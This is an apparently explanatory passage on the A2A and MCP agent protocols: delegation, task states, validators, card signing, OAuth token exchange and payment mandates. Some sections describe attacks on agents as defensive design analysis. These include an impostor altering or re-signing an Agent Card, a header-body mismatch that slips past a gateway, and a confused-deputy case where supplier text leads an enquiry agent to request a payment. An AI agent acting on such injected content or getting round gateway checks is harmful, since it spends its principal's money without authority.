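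| Use cases for agent protocols | Individual IETF participants | Draft |

The draft in the last row shows that formal standardisation is at an early stage. It collects examples of what agents need from a protocol, including long-running exchanges, delegation and security, so that the IETF can decide what to standardise and where proposals such as A2A and MCP fall short. Its file name marks it as an individual submission, which anyone may make and which lapses after six months unless someone renews it. A company that advertises conformity with an "IETF draft" may therefore be conforming to a text the IETF has never endorsed.

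A W3C community group has been working on agent protocols since 2025, and ANP's developers are among its participants. Anyone can join a community group, and its reports are not W3C standards. The W3C has adopted a standard for decentralised identifiers, but that is a separate document and is not specific to AI agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It is meant to support industry-developed standards and open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on how companies should identify agents and limit what they may do. This work may eventually influence what large buyers demand from agent suppliers, but it did not give developers a new message format to implement.

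### Supporters, cards and downloads

The Linux Foundation announced in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations support A2A. This is the highest figure for the standard's adoption, but A2A has hardly any presence on the web's largest sites. The Foundation doesn't define support. Its list includes Amazon, Microsoft and SAP, which have built A2A into products, but a company could presumably also join by lending its name.

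A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number at over 100 technology companies. The Linux Foundation (2025) had already given that figure the previous June, so Google may have repeated it, or it may have left out organisations that aren't technology companies. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation was still saying "over 150". None of these announcements reports how many tasks agents delegate through A2A. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) says developers can now use A2A 1.0 in the company's agent framework, but doesn't report how many do.

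*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page that the software directory APIs.io had online in September 2026, reports finding Agent Cards from 421 providers in the directory. APIs.io grades 258 of the cards as conformant with version 1.0. Another 124 fail an important check, and 36 are at the address that A2A abandoned in 2025. APIs.io concludes that the format "is fragmenting faster than it is spreading", but a single count can't show how fast either is happening.

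The grading looks faulty. Version 1.0 uses the field name `supportedInterfaces`, as another guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains, but APIs.io penalises that name and expects `additionalInterfaces`, which belongs to version 0.3. APIs.io also fails cards that don't declare a `protocolVersion`. Version 1.0 moved that field inside each interface entry, so a checker that looks for it in the old place would miss it. Ten of the first 14 cards listed as conformant declare version 0.3. The figure of 258 is therefore probably closer to the number of cards that fit the old layout, and some of the 124 failures may be correct 1.0 cards. The total of 421 doesn't depend on the grading.

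A published card also doesn't show that anyone uses the agent. Many of the cards with the most skills belong to small services that charge other agents per call for data or software functions. The longest card lists 116 skills and belongs to a service that offers company data from official registers in France and elsewhere in Europe. A furniture maker could use that data to check a new supplier, but the card doesn't show how many customers the service has.

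By contrast, when the personal website veda.ng checked 28 prominent consumer and business sites in August 2026, it found no Agent Card on any of them. (LinkedIn and Netflix returned an ordinary web page at the address for the card, which a careless program might have counted.) Even if the 28 had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with up to about 10 per cent of such sites having cards. The check also misses agents that companies run privately or open only to partners. At least 12 of the 28 sites had published `llms.txt`, a text file that helps language models read a site, so these companies are evidently willing to publish files for machines. Publishing an Agent Card requires more, because there has to be a working agent behind it that strangers can contact and perhaps attack.

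The same audit compared downloads of the libraries developers use to build with each protocol. In 30 days, programmers and automated systems downloaded MCP's Python library 328 million times and A2A's 14 million times, a ratio of about 23 to 1. For JavaScript, the audit gives 198 million downloads for MCP and 803 for A2A. The A2A figure is almost certainly wrong, because it counts a package named `a2a`, while the A2A project publishes its JavaScript library as `@a2a-js/sdk`. The Python figures are therefore more useful for comparing the two protocols.

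Download counts also don't measure the number of users, because a company's test system may fetch the same library every time a programmer changes a line of code, and MCP's library often arrives as a component of another product. The trend is probably still real. According to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Anthropic counted 97 million monthly downloads and more than 10,000 MCP servers in December 2025. If the counts are comparable, downloads grew more than fivefold in eight months. The same article found no survey, case study or named company behind the popular claim that MCP makes agent deployment 40 to 60 per cent faster.

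PPC Land, a news site about advertising, has the lowest figure for use among AI companies. According to a picture caption in Rijo (2026), *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption doesn't name the firms or define use. The count could be very different depending on whether a firm qualifies by selling a product that supports A2A or only by running its own agents on it. Without these details, the figure can't be compared with the Linux Foundation's 150, and it would be unwise to cite it as the protocol's market share.

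Named deployments are better evidence, although most accounts of them come from the protocol's promoters. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that users can ask their phone's assistant to start a WeChat call. In this case one company's agent passes work to another's, which is the purpose of A2A, but the foundation gives no figures for how often this happens. In advertising, Rijo describes example agents from the trade body IAB Tech Lab that mainly use MCP, with A2A for conversational queries.

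Eon, a cloud data company, gives a more candid account in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026). Its engineers had built an assistant from several specialised agents and had to move three of them out of the main program. They connected the three through A2A to avoid writing separate message rules for each. They would choose A2A again, but it didn't carry the identity of the person who had asked the question, or enough information about an answer's sources for a second person to check it. A validator would have the same difficulty checking answers, which Eon faced even though all the agents were its own.

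The furniture maker needs to know whether its timber supplier runs an agent that accepts A2A requests, and which version of A2A the agent supports. Adoption figures can't show this, but the company can ask the supplier for the address of its Agent Card and send the agent a harmless request, such as one for a copy of an old invoice.

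## How does one agent delegate work to another?

The furniture maker still has to find out whether its workshop manager agreed to the €160 express delivery charge on the €4,310 invoice. It can ask the supplier's agent to explain the charge. It uses a separate enquiry agent with no access to the bank, because the reply will be text from outside the company. The enquiry agent sends its question through A2A, and the supplier's agent searches its own records through MCP.

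### The four objects of A2A

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects: the Agent Card, the task, the message and the artifact. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a current state and a history. A message is a single communication from one agent to the other, and its parts can contain text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. An artifact is a result of the task, such as a report or a corrected invoice, and has the same kinds of parts. The client is the agent that asks for the work, and the remote agent does it.

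Messages and artifacts can hold the same content but have different purposes. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a remote agent should return results as artifacts and use messages for questions and progress reports. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may never receive some of them, so the specification forbids relying on messages for critical information. If the supplier's agent mentions in a progress report that customers have 14 days to dispute a charge, for example, the enquiry agent might miss it.

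### Asking about the €160

The enquiry agent starts by fetching the supplier's card from a fixed path on the supplier's web domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card is in JSON, a common text format for data with named fields. A short one could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Timber supplier accounts agent",
  "description": "Answers customers' questions about invoices.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
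  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://grpc.timber.example/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
    {"url": "https://agent.timber.example/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerToken": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
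  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "explain-invoice", "name": "Explain an invoice",
     "description": "Explains individual lines of an invoice.",
     "tags": ["invoices"]}
  ]
}
```

The supplier lists its interfaces in order of preference. Each entry gives an address, an A2A version and a binding, which is the technical format for requests. The first entry uses gRPC, which the enquiry agent's software can't use, so the agent takes the second, which uses ordinary web requests. It can still use all the same functions, because an agent must offer them through every binding it lists.

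The `Bearer` scheme requires the client to send a token, a kind of password, with each request. The enquiry agent must get the token outside A2A, perhaps from the supplier's customer portal. The optional `securityRequirements` field specifies which of the listed login methods a client needs.

The skills are described in ordinary language, and another agent's model can use the descriptions to decide whether to send work to this agent. An owner can add examples, which Ghumare considers closer to product copy than to documentation. The format includes no test of whether the agent can explain an invoice.

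The enquiry agent then sends its question:

```http
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agent.timber.example
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer (the token)
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Please explain the express delivery line on invoice 2093."}
    ]
  }
}
```

`ROLE_USER` identifies the client, even when the client is a program. The version header is easy to forget, and a remote agent must treat a request without it as version 0.3.

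The supplier's agent could answer a simple question with a message and never create a task. In this case it creates a task, `task-88`, and puts it in the state `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`, with a message asking for the order number. The enquiry agent sends a second message that contains the task's identifier and the number 7731. The supplier's agent finds the charge and returns the finished task:

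```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-88",
    "contextId": "ctx-19",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "artifact-1",
      "name": "Explanation of invoice line",
      "parts": [
        {"text": "Express delivery, ordered by your workshop manager."}
      ]
    }]
  }
}
```

The context identifier, `ctx-19`, links this task to any later ones in the same conversation.

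The specification is inconsistent about how long the client must wait for the first reply. One passage requires the remote agent to answer immediately. Another makes the call wait until the task ends or needs input, unless the client has set `returnImmediately` to true. Ghumare interprets waiting as the default and suspects that it causes many calls to time out. A client that can't wait should set `returnImmediately` to true, and every client should be able to handle a task that is still running.

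### What "completed" means

A task is always in one of eight states (a ninth value covers cases where the state is unknown):

| Group | States | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | Wait, ask for an update or request cancellation |
| Interrupted | Input required, authorisation required | Supply the information or permission |
| Terminal | Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | Collect any artifacts, but send no more messages to this task |

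The remote agent sets all of these states. The specification defines "completed" as finished successfully, but it doesn't require a test of the result or the client's approval. A completed task therefore means only that the remote agent reports having finished. In the example, the supplier's agent has answered the question it received, so "completed" is fair. But the artifact treats "Could this come any sooner?" as an order, which is the point in dispute.

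"Rejected" means that the remote agent declined to do the task, not that a validator refused the result. If the furniture maker's validator refuses the explanation, task-88 stays completed.

The enquiry agent can't reopen the task either, because a message to a task in a terminal state returns an error. It has to start a new task in the same context and can list task-88 as a reference. Each retry is a separate task on the supplier's side, so the furniture maker's orchestrator has to keep its own record of how many attempts it has made and which answers its validator has rejected.

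In the "authorisation required" state, the remote agent pauses until it gets permission. The specification's examples include a person's approval of a destructive action. This resembles the action gates described earlier, except that the remote agent decides when to pause. A client can ask the remote agent to cancel the work, but the work may already be finished or at a stage that the agent can't interrupt.

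### Following a slow task

Looking up an invoice takes seconds, but the answer may take a day if the supplier's agent has to ask the haulier for a delivery record. A2A gives the client three ways to track such a task.

With polling, the client requests the task's current state at intervals. This works even if the client's firewall blocks all incoming connections, but most requests return nothing new. A client that polls every ten seconds during a twenty-minute job sends about 120 requests. With streaming, the client keeps a connection open and the remote agent sends each change as it happens. If the connection breaks, the client can subscribe again. The new stream starts with the task's current state, but the client may have missed messages while it was disconnected.

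With push notifications, the client registers a web address and the remote agent sends updates there. The client doesn't need to keep a connection open, so this method suits jobs that take hours, but the address has to be reachable from outside. The remote agent must try to deliver each notification at least once. It may retry after a failure and may give up after repeated failures, so a notification can arrive twice or not at all.

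If the furniture maker's orchestrator released the €4,310 whenever it received notice that a task was complete, a duplicate notice would trigger a second transfer unless the rule against duplicate payments stopped it. It is safer to use the notice only as a prompt to fetch the task and check it. The specification also requires the client to confirm that it expects the task, since anyone who discovers the address for notices could send one.

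### Searching the supplier's records

To answer the question, the supplier's agent had to search its own records. For this it became a client itself, this time under MCP. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, in this case a search of the supplier's order database. The server publishes a list of its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. The supplier's agent picks one and calls it:

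```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: records.timber.example
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: find_invoice
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_invoice",
    "arguments": {"invoice": "2093", "order": "7731"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
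      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        {"name": "supplier-accounts", "version": "1.0"}
    }
  }
}
```

The search result contains the €160 line and, in the notes on the order, the manager's message, "Could this come any sooner?" The supplier's agent interprets the message as an order for express delivery and writes its artifact on that basis. The furniture maker receives the artifact but not the search result.

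The long `_meta` block is new. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, released the final version of a major revision on 28 July 2026. Before that, the client and server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a version and exchanged lists of supported features. The server could then issue a session number, which the client repeated in every later request. This caused trouble for busy services that run many copies of the same server, because either each client had to keep returning to the copy that had issued its number, or all the copies had to share a record of the sessions.

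The revision removes the handshake and the session. Each request now contains the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can get a list of a server's features in advance by sending a separate request, `server/discover`. According to the changelog, servers must support this request, but clients don't have to use it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

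Without sessions, if the connection breaks while the server is sending its response, the client can no longer pick up where it left off and has to make the request again under a new number. Repeating a search is harmless, but if the supplier's agent was issuing a refund and the server had already paid it when the connection broke, the repeated request could pay it again. Because the repeated request has a new number, the server can't use that number to spot the duplicate, so the refund tool needs its own way to recognise one, such as the invoice number.

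### State that the model can read

Many jobs still take several calls that depend on one another. Under the revision, the server returns an explicit handle, which is an identifier that the model includes in later calls like any other input. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives the example of a shop, where one tool creates a basket and returns its number. The model then passes this number to the tool that adds a delivery address and to the one that confirms the order. Similarly, the supplier's agent could open a file on the disputed charge and use the file's number to add documents.

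The Model Context Protocol team argues that this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle, reason about it and pass it from one step to another. The team bases this on experience and gives no measurements. Visible handles should also help validators, which can use the handles in the trace to check that every document went into the right file. But a model can copy the wrong number, and knowing a number doesn't prove the right to use it, so the server still has to check that the caller is allowed to open the file.

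Sometimes a server needs an answer before it can finish a call. If the supplier's agent asks for a €160 credit note, for example, the server may need confirmation first. It returns a result of type `input_required` with its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The release candidate published in May spelled the value `inputRequired`, so developers should check the spelling in the final specification.

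Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for tools that would otherwise keep the client waiting a long time. The client declares that it supports the extension, and the server decides for each call whether to return the result or a task identifier. If it receives an identifier, the client polls for the result, answers any questions in a separate request, and can ask the server to cancel, although, as in A2A, the server doesn't have to stop.

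Vaswani (2026) explains in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* that, in the experimental version from November 2025, the client had to stop polling and hold a connection open when a server had a question, even though tasks were meant to avoid that kind of wait. The new version has no command to list tasks because, without sessions, a server can't safely limit the list to one client's work. The client should therefore store each task identifier somewhere that survives a crash. A2A kept its list command and requires the remote agent to show each logged-in client only the tasks that client is allowed to see.

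A status of "completed" is even weaker evidence of success in MCP than in A2A. A task in the extension counts as completed whenever the tool returns a result, even one with `isError` set to true. The extension reserves "failed" for protocol errors. If the supplier's order archive is offline and the search tool returns an error message, the task can still be "completed", and an agent that checks only the status might conclude that the search found nothing on the order.

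### What each side can see and control

For a validator, the difference between A2A and MCP lies in who chooses the steps and who can see them.

| | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| What the caller knows beforehand | Skills, described in words | Each tool's description and the inputs it takes |
| Who chooses the steps | The remote agent | The calling agent |
| What the caller can see | States, messages and artifacts | Every call it makes and every result |
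| What the other side can see | Whatever the client sends in its messages | The inputs of each call and basic data about the client |
| How the caller stops long work | It asks, and the remote agent may not stop | It asks, and the server may not stop |

In the example, the enquiry agent chose only the question. The supplier's agent chose to search by invoice number and could have searched again with other terms, in which case its trace would include both searches.

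This boundary can shift, because the owner of an MCP server can put an entire agent behind a single tool, and the caller then sees no more of that agent's work than an A2A client would. MCP has also let a server send requests back to the client, asking the client's model to write text for it, a feature called sampling. The July revision deprecates sampling, so it will keep working for at least a year, but new software shouldn't adopt it. Jaiswal explains that sampling had made it less clear which side trusted the other.

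### Why A2A hides the other agent

A2A lets agents work together without sharing their plans, memory or tools, and its specification lists this opacity as a guiding principle. Opacity protects the supplier, whose records contain other customers' prices. Its agent's instructions may also specify the largest charge the agent can waive to settle a dispute, and a customer who knew that limit would ask for the full amount.

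Opacity also makes it easier to connect agents of different designs. The supplier can switch models or rebuild its agent in another framework without the furniture maker having to change anything, as long as the messages keep to the format. If agents had to share their plans, the standard would need a common format for plans, and developers would have to agree on what a plan is.

Delegated work is hard to check because the client, like the models that Sheshanarayana and Goli tested on shortened records, can't see the work behind the result unless the remote agent volunteers more. The supplier's agent may have found the manager's message and misread it, applied a standard charge and guessed at the reason, or made the reason up. The client would receive the same artifact and "completed" state in each case.

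The furniture maker could demand the full trace, but the supplier would probably refuse. Even if it agreed, its trace would be weaker evidence than one from the furniture maker's own system, because the supplier's software would have recorded it and the furniture maker couldn't tell whether anything was missing.

It is more practical for the enquiry agent to ask only for the evidence behind a single claim, in this case a copy of the message in which the manager ordered express delivery. The supplier reveals nothing new by sending it, because the message came from the furniture maker, and a validator can compare the copy with the furniture maker's sent mail. This doesn't work for every claim. If the supplier's agent replied that the standard delivery slots had been full that week, the furniture maker would have no record to check that against.

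An agent can also be partly opaque. A2A lets it show a more detailed card to clients that have logged in, so the supplier can hide some skills from the public and still show them to customers. One of these skills could return the documents behind a charge.

### Where a validator fits

A validator inside the furniture maker can see the question, the artifact, the purchase order and the company's own correspondence. It can hold the explanation back from the payment agent until the check is done. It would find the manager's message in the sent mail and see that the manager asked a question rather than placing the order claimed in the artifact. It can't find out how the supplier's agent reached its answer, but it doesn't need to know that to check this charge.

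A validator inside the supplier has better evidence, because it can read the search result as well as the draft artifact. It could detect the mismatch and block the artifact before the supplier sends it. However, the supplier runs the validator and has an interest in collecting the €160. A2A also has no standard way for the furniture maker to confirm that the check took place.

A company can also put its validator at a gateway, a program that all of its agents' traffic passes through. One set of rules then covers every agent, including any that a department adds later. The new MCP headers make this easier because they give the method and tool name outside the request body. The supplier's gateway could let `find_invoice` through and hold `issue_credit_note` for approval without reading the body. This is safe only if the server rejects requests whose headers and body don't match, as the revision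 requires. Otherwise an agent could name a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body.

A gateway can't enforce a rule about amounts from the tool's name alone. It has to read the body, unless the server has the client copy a chosen input, such as the amount, into a separate header. The A2A specification requires encryption for agents in production, so a gateway can read A2A messages only if the encrypted connection ends at the gateway. Push notifications arrive on a separate connection that the remote agent opens, so the gateway must cover that connection as well as outgoing requests.

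Finally, the validator can itself be an A2A agent, with a card that lists a skill such as checking invoices against orders. The furniture maker would send it the artifact and the purchase order, and receive the verdict as another artifact. The company could replace one such validator with another, and in a dispute both parties might accept a validator that belongs to neither. But the company would have to send confidential documents to an outsider, and the validator would be as opaque as the agent it checks.

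When such a validator finds that an invoice is wrong, its own task is still "completed", because it has finished the check. The orchestrator therefore has to read the verdict in the artifact. If it looked only at the task's state, it would treat the rejection as an approval and pay the invoice.

An outside validator can follow a task before the artifact is finished, because A2A allows several clients to stream the same task. Every stream must receive the same events in the same order. If the supplier gave it access, a validator could follow task-88 alongside the enquiry agent and object before the task ended. It would see only the states, messages and artifacts that the supplier's agent sent.

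### Verdicts, evidence and appeals

Neither standard defines many fields for validation. A2A's objects have no field for a verdict on another agent's work, the evidence behind a claim, or an appeal. MCP has the error flag, and a server can publish a schema that formally describes the fields a tool's output should contain. Ordinary software can then check that the amount is a number, but not that it is correct. The changelog for the July revision lists no verdict or appeal field either.

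Developers can use extensions to add data that the core A2A standard lacks. Each extension has its own identifier, agents list the extension on their cards, and clients request it in a header. The specification gives the example of an extension for citations. An artifact that uses it lists its sources, each with a title, authors, a web address, the date of access and the relevant passage. If the supplier's agent supported something similar, its explanation could include the manager's exact words. The furniture maker's validator would still need to compare that passage with the sent mail, because the supplier's agent fills in the citation itself.

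The two companies could use the same mechanism for verdicts by agreeing on an extension with fields for the claim, the verdict, the location of the evidence and the name of the validator. An orchestrator could read these fields without interpreting a sentence, so it would not mistake a finished check for a favourable one.

Extensions are less useful to a client that wants to require evidence. If the client asks for an extension that the remote agent doesn't support, the agent should ignore the extension and continue the task. The furniture maker would receive an ordinary explanation with no citations and no error. Its orchestrator therefore has to check whether the artifact contains the evidence, and treat any claim without a citation as unsupported.

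Data can also get lost in the other direction, since A2A software should skip any fields it doesn't recognise. If the supplier's own validator marked an invoice "under review, do not pay yet" in an extension that the furniture maker's software didn't know, the software would drop the warning and process the rest. The supplier can prevent this by declaring the extension as required on its card. Its agent must then return an error to any client that hasn't declared support for the extension, which would turn away customers with older software.

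The client can appeal only by making another request. The enquiry agent could start a second task that refers to task-88, attach the manager's message, and ask the supplier to withdraw the €160 charge. The agent that gave the disputed answer would normally handle this task too, and could mark it "completed" whether it withdrew the charge or repeated its explanation. If it doesn't withdraw the charge, the furniture maker will have to raise it with a person at the supplier.

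## How does an agent establish another's identity and authority?

When the enquiry agent asked about the €160, it assumed the card it had fetched was the supplier's. The supplier's agent had to decide whether the caller was really a customer before it opened that customer's invoices. Each side has to find out up to four things about the other, and each of these things needs a separate mechanism.

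| Question | Mechanism | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this Agent Card? | A digital signature on the card | The timber supplier |
| Who is calling? | Authentication | The furniture maker's payment agent |
| For whom does the caller act? | A delegation credential | The finance manager |
| What may the caller do? | Limited permissions | Pay this supplier up to €4,150 |

### Signing a card

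The enquiry agent fetched the card over an encrypted web connection. During setup, the server presents a certificate, and the client checks that an authority it trusts issued that certificate for the domain. This shows that the card came from `timber.example`. The check doesn't help if the agent got the card from a catalogue of agents, or if someone broke into the supplier's web server and replaced the file.

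A signature stays with the card wherever the client finds it. AG2's *Card Signing*, a page in an agent framework's documentation, explains that this matters because someone who can alter a card could send the client's requests to another server, remove a login requirement or add skills the agent doesn't have.

The supplier signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A2A Protocol uses the format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *RFC 7515*, defined for signed data on the web. The supplier's software goes through five steps:

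1. It removes the `signatures` field, which can't be part of the text it signs, and most fields that only hold a default value.
2. It rewrites the rest in a canonical form, with the fields in alphabetical order, no unnecessary spaces and one way of writing each number.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing method and the key.
4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with the private key.
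5. It adds the header and the signature to the card.

The canonical form is necessary because a signature covers exact characters. Two programs may store the same card with the fields in a different order, and without a canonical form the signature check would fail even though nobody had changed the content.

The header might look like this before encoding:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
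  "kid": "timber-2026",
  "jku": "https://keys.timber.example/agents.json"
}
```

`kid` identifies the key, and the optional `jku` is a web address where the client can find the public key. To check the card, the client gets this key, repeats the first two steps on the card it received, and tests the signature against the result. If an impostor has replaced the supplier's address with their own, the check fails because the text no longer matches what the supplier signed.

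### Where the trusted key comes from

The impostor can avoid this by signing the altered card himself. He puts the address of his own key file in `jku`, the client fetches his public key from there, and the signature passes. The check shows only that whoever holds the matching private key signed the card, so the client needs another reason to believe that the key belongs to the timber supplier.

The specification lets clients keep a store of trusted keys. When the furniture maker opens an account with the supplier, it could ask for the supplier's public key through the same contact that confirmed the bank details. Alternatively, it could accept only key files on the domain named in the contract. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post on the software vendor API7's website, adds that a company has to decide which signing methods it allows and what happens when a supplier withdraws a key.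 A card can have several signatures, so the supplier can sign with both its old and new keys while customers switch over.

The impostor could also delete the signature. Signing is optional in A2A 1.0, so an unsigned card isn't suspicious in itself. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2's framework, both signing and checking are off by default. The furniture maker can at least have its software record which suppliers sign their cards and reject an unsigned card from any of them.

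A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the agent has the skills listed on the card or that the company that signed it is honest.

*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a proposal by two Cisco engineers, would also let an agent show only part of a signed card. A registry replaces each hideable field with a hash, a short code computed from the field's content and a random value. The agent then reveals the fields a customer needs, and the customer recomputes their hashes to confirm they match the signed card. The random value stops outsiders from uncovering hidden skills by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results. The card also contains the agent's public key, so the agent can prove the card is its own by signing a fresh statement with its private key.

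This is an individual draft without IETF endorsement, and the February 2026 version was due to expire on 1 September. Under its instructions, card issuers hash the encoded field but verifiers hash the decoded one, so the hashes would never match if both followed the text literally. The draft is also meant to stop customers from linking an agent's different presentations, but every card openly shows an identifier that must stay the same for that agent, so two customers could link them by comparing cards.

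### Authenticating the caller

The supplier's agent publishes a card but can't see one for the caller. A2A Protocol requires it to authenticate every request using a login method listed on its card. These methods include API keys, access tokens and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.

The methods differ in what a thief would need to impersonate an agent. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it. With mutual TLS, the caller has to prove during the connection that it holds a private key, so a copy of an earlier message isn't enough.

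How much the supplier can learn about a caller also depends on how the furniture maker issues credentials. If all the furniture maker's agents share one API key, the supplier can confirm that the caller belongs to this customer but can't tell the enquiry agent from the payment agent, so it has to give both the same access.

Authentication would stop the impostor who sent an invoice with the correct order number and his own bank account. If the furniture maker accepted invoices only from suppliers' authenticated agents, the impostor would also need the supplier's credential. But if he stole it, his invoice would look more trustworthy than before, which is one reason to keep comparing bank accounts with the list on file.

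### Acting for someone else

A payment agent has no money of its own, so the bank needs to know on whose behalf it is paying. OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons on the web, lets an authorisation server issue tokens that give a program limited access to someone's account. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) extends OAuth so that a program can exchange one token for another.

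A payment agent can act for a company's finance manager through impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies it as the manager, so the bank can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the manager and the agent. Delegation is the better choice here because, if a payment is wrong, the company can see whether the manager or the agent made it.

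The exchange takes one request. The payment agent sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the manager, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It adds the service it wants to use and the scope, meaning the permissions it wants. The server checks both tokens, applies its own rules and may issue a new token with contents like these:

```json
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
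  "act": {"sub": "payment-agent"},
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "pay:timber-supplier"
}
```

The `act` field identifies the acting agent. If that agent delegates further, the next token can nest the earlier agents inside its `act` field to record the delegation chain.

### A €5,000 limit passed along a chain

Suppose the finance manager authorises payments only to the timber supplier, each of up to €5,000. The orchestrator receives this authority and passes part of it to the payment agent. The payment agent then passes part of its own authority to a connector, the program that sends instructions to the bank.

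| Credential held by | May pay | Limit | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The timber supplier | €5,000 per payment | 30 days |
| Payment agent | The timber supplier, for order 7731 | €4,150 | One day |
| Bank connector | The timber supplier, for order 7731, to the account on file | €4,150, once | Five minutes |

Each credential can permit only actions that the previous one permits. If the payment agent asks for a credential to pay €4,310, the authorisation server should refuse because the agent's own limit is €4,150, even though the manager's limit would allow the payment. The orchestrator could issue a new credential for €4,310, ideally after someone has resolved the €160 difference.

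Token exchange allows such a chain but doesn't guarantee it. Jones and colleagues let each authorisation server decide what to issue, so a badly configured server could issue a token with broader permissions than the one it received. The exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the manager withdraws the authority at noon, tokens that agents obtained at eleven may work until they expire, unless the company has built a way to pass on the withdrawal. The connector's credential limits that risk because it expires after five minutes.

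Narrowing each credential also doesn't limit total spending. If the manager had meant €5,000 for the whole month, the orchestrator could still issue two payment agents credentials for €3,000 each. Both credentials are narrower than its own, but together they allow €6,000. To enforce a monthly limit, one place that every payment goes through, such as the bank, has to keep a running total.

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, adapt these methods to AI agents with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second describes the agent. In the third, the delegation, the user states what the agent may do and for how long. A service can then check whether the agent making a request is acting for a real person. They also propose translating permissions that a user writes in ordinary language into precise rules that software enforces.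 The manager should read the translation before it takes effect, just as a person should read the rules of an action gate.

If two companies use different authorisation servers, they also have to agree on how a token describes a delegation chain. McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards provide the parts, notably the `act` field, but no consistent way to use them across different kinds of token. He proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, which is another individual draft.

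In A2A, an agent that needs permission partway through a task can ask its client, which may ask its own client in turn. If the credential granting that permission comes back through the same chain of messages, every agent along the way can read it. The specification therefore advises sending the credential directly to the requesting agent over a separate secure connection. Where that isn't possible, it recommends credentials that only the requesting agent can use.

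### The confused deputy

A program can have valid authority and still use it for the wrong person. Norm Hardy described the standard case in 1988 and called it a confused deputy. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The file with customers' bills was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it never checked whose permission it was using.

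The furniture maker could build one by accident. Its enquiry agent has no access to the bank, but suppose it can send messages to the payment agent. If something in a supplier's reply leads the enquiry agent to request a payment of €160, every login is correct and the payment agent correctly identifies the sender. The payment agent then checks its own permissions, finds that it may pay this supplier, and pays.

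A delegation credential prevents this if the payment agent acts only on authority that comes with the request. The enquiry agent has no payment credential to pass on, so its request fails. The credential does not protect against bad requests that fall within the delegated authority. If the orchestrator, which does have authority to make payments, accepts a false invoice for €4,150, every credential in the chain will be valid.

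### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025 as an addition to A2A and MCP, applies delegation to purchases. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a buyer has agreed to. In the announced version, a cart mandate covers a purchase that the buyer approves in person. The merchant and the buyer both sign a record of the exact goods and price. An intent mandate covers purchases that an agent makes while the buyer is away, and sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved.

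For the furniture maker, the finance manager could sign an intent mandate for timber from this supplier, up to €5,000, until the end of June. The supplier's agent would offer a signed cart for €4,150, and the payment agent could accept it because it meets the conditions. When the supplier later added €160 for express delivery, both companies would have a record showing that the order didn't include it, and asking "Could this come any sooner?" would not count as a new signature.

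The protocol was designed for online shopping, where the buyer pays before delivery. A company that pays by invoice after 30 days would have to create the mandate when it places the order. The signature proves only that the manager approved the terms. The supplier may still deliver damaged timber, and a manager who signs dozens of mandates a day may read them as carelessly as users read permission prompts.

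### AgentRFC and the gaps in the specifications

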